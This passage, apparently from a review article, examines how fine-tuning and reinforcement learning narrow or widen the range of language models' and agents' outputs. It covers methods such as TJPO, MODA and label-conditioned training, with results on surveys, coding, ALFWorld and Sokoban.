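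The researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on answers to three social surveys. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median was within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. Smaller training sets sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio began close to 1, rose to 2.22 on one survey, and then fell back towards 1 as the researchers added examples.

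The same four models also wrote programs for coding problems, and the researchers compared how much the programs varied in structure with how much accepted human solutions did. Before fine-tuning, the median ratio of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models above 1 and both Gemma models below it. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to 1. The Qwen models' extra variety may not have been useful, because their programs only had to parse as Python, whereas the human programs had to be correct.

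Skobelev and colleagues prove that fine-tuning must correct the range if it brings the model close enough to the target:

|model's matching probability − people's matching probability| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model).

The KL divergence on the right is the part of the average SFT loss that training can remove. If it falls to 0.01, the two matching probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. SFT on varied examples therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's range, but it can if there are too few examples.

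The reverse does not hold, because the ratio, like the other measures of range, does not depend on which answer a model chooses most often. A model can score exactly 1 even if its most frequent answer is wrong.

The right target for a matched range depends on the task. When a model simulates survey respondents, its answers should vary as much as people's do. Xu and Zhang also tested their method on a survey of values, but they counted any increase in entropy as an improvement, so their results do not show whether the models became more like people. In a game such as matching pennies, the target might be the equilibrium mixture. For a household agent, which routes work matters more than how often people use each one.

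### Rewarding different courses of action

Fu and colleagues' method, Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization (TJPO), widens an agent's range of strategies during reinforcement learning. It builds on GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. The model attempts each task eight times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the average of the eight.

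Adding a bonus for the whole group's variety would have no effect, because every attempt would receive the same bonus and subtracting the group average would remove it. TJPO therefore gives each attempt its own credit:

1. Describe each attempt with a list of numbers chosen in advance, such as the share of its movements that went to each location.
2. Calculate the average distance between that list and those of the other attempts.
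3. Subtract the group's mean from this figure and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Multiply the result by a weight, λ, and add it to the attempt's ordinary training score.

Suppose four attempts deliver the parcel, three through the hall and one through the garden. The hall is represented as (1, 0) and the garden as (0, 1), so they are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The average distance to the other three attempts is 0.47 for each hall attempt and 1.41 for the garden attempt, which standardise to −0.58 and 1.73. With λ = 0.3, the credits are −0.17 and 0.52. Because all four attempts succeeded, comparing their rewards favours none of them, and the credit shifts probability towards the garden. This works against the tendency, described by Sinha and colleagues, for the more likely successful strategy to gain probability faster.

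Failed attempts can earn the credit too. If the fourth attempt had failed in the cellar, its reward score would be −1.73 and its credit 0.52, for a total of −1.21. Training would still discourage the cellar, but less strongly. If all four attempts failed, the most unusual one would get the most credit.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on 128 ALFWorld tasks with eight runs of each:

| | Success | Variety in types of action | Variety in locations |
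|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GiGPO | 91.6% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| TJPO, credit for types of action | 86.8% | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| TJPO, credit for locations | 90.5% | 0.060 | 0.132 |

Each version most increased the kind of variety it rewarded, but success fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. The variety figures count only successful runs, so failures did not inflate them. A second form of the credit gives less to near-duplicates. Its version for actions more than doubled its own measure of variety without reducing success. Its version for locations more than tripled the corresponding measure, but success fell to 87.8 per cent. Each version was trained only once, so differences of a few points may not recur.

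The second environment was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Giving one agent credit for different sequences of directions raised the measure of variety in those sequences from 0.015 to 0.068, and the agent solved 84.3 per cent of puzzles. Giving another agent credit for visiting different squares raised the measure of variety in squares visited from 0.009 to 0.052, and that agent solved 80.6 per cent.

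The extra variety in ALFWorld included real alternatives. When the task was to clean a ladle and put it on the dining table, the ordinary agent took the same six actions in all eight runs. The TJPO agent fetched a different ladle, from a countertop, in two of its eight runs. The ordinary agent's narrow range therefore came from what training reinforced, not from an inability to learn other routes. But TJPO requires someone to decide in advance which differences matter. Rewarding an agent for visiting different locations doesn't directly encourage it to vary anything else.

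### Building variety in from the start

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MODA, which trains one model to answer differently under different role numbers. The prompt contains only a line such as "You are role 3", and training rewards each answer for its distance from the most similar answer by another role. Unlike TJPO, MODA gives this reward only to answers that pass a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to the same request. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the original Qwen3-8B gave 18. The trained model's average score on general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points.

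Some of the reported gains in diversity were measured with an embedding metric much like the one that MODA rewards, so the count of shades is more convincing evidence. The method may also create differences between roles without widening the range of any single role. A developer who runs many copies of an agent could benefit from giving each copy a different number, but *Forty Shades of Blue* tests the method only on text and not on actions.

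Springer and colleagues' remedy is the most expensive, because it begins in pretraining. They had a language model label each passage of the pretraining text with details such as its topic, location and characters, and put the labels before the passage. During SFT they labelled the example answers in the same way, but trained the model only on the answers. The finished model first writes labels, which draw on the variety of the pretraining text, and then writes an answer that fits them.

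| Entropy of story features | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Training with labels | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The method barely reduced performance. At 2.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3 per cent with labels and 62.4 per cent without. But the labels had to be present when the model wrote its answers. When the 2.5B model had to answer without them, its score fell to 7.01, close to that of ordinary SFT.

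A further experiment supports the idea that training on narrow examples narrows a model's outputs. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, the variety of the models' stories followed the variety of the training set, but with labels it depended on the training set much less. For an agent, a label could specify the strategy before the agent starts planning, but nobody has tested whether this would preserve a range of actions.

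### Does a wider range improve results?

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *FML-bench* that agents with more varied attempts get better results. Their agents tried to improve existing machine-learning methods on eight research problems, such as protecting private data or learning from few examples. The researchers computed an embedding of the agent's code after each change and measured exploration as the average distance of these embeddings from their centre. Agents designed to explore broadly had higher exploration scores and performed better, and exploration and performance were positively correlated on several of the tasks.

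This does not establish that exploration caused the improvement, because agents with different designs differ in more than how much they explore. The scoring also favours variety, since an agent's result is its best score across all attempts. Suppose two agents' attempts have the same average score and vary around it in a bell curve, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 points. The best of ten attempts will be about 1.5 points above average for the first agent and 3.1 for the second. The wider spread helps only someone who can test every attempt and keep the best.

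Zou and colleagues also measure variety within a run, not between runs. Even steady work on one idea could raise the variety score, because each change builds on the previous code and moves it further from the starting version.

TJPO allows a better test, because the model and the software stay the same and only the training reward for variety changes. On ordinary ALFWorld tasks, a wider range of strategies made little difference: success was 91.6 per cent with no reward for variety and 92.1, 90.5 and 90.0 per cent as λ rose to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A wider range helped when some routes were ruled out. In addition to the test that made locations unavailable, Fu and colleagues ran one that left locations open but told the agents to avoid some of them. The agent with the wider range completed the task and obeyed the instruction in 85.4 per cent of runs, compared with 77.1 per cent for the ordinary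 agent. Both tests use the same 15 tasks, which the researchers chose because each had at least two separate solutions, so the benefit is likely to be smaller on tasks with only one.
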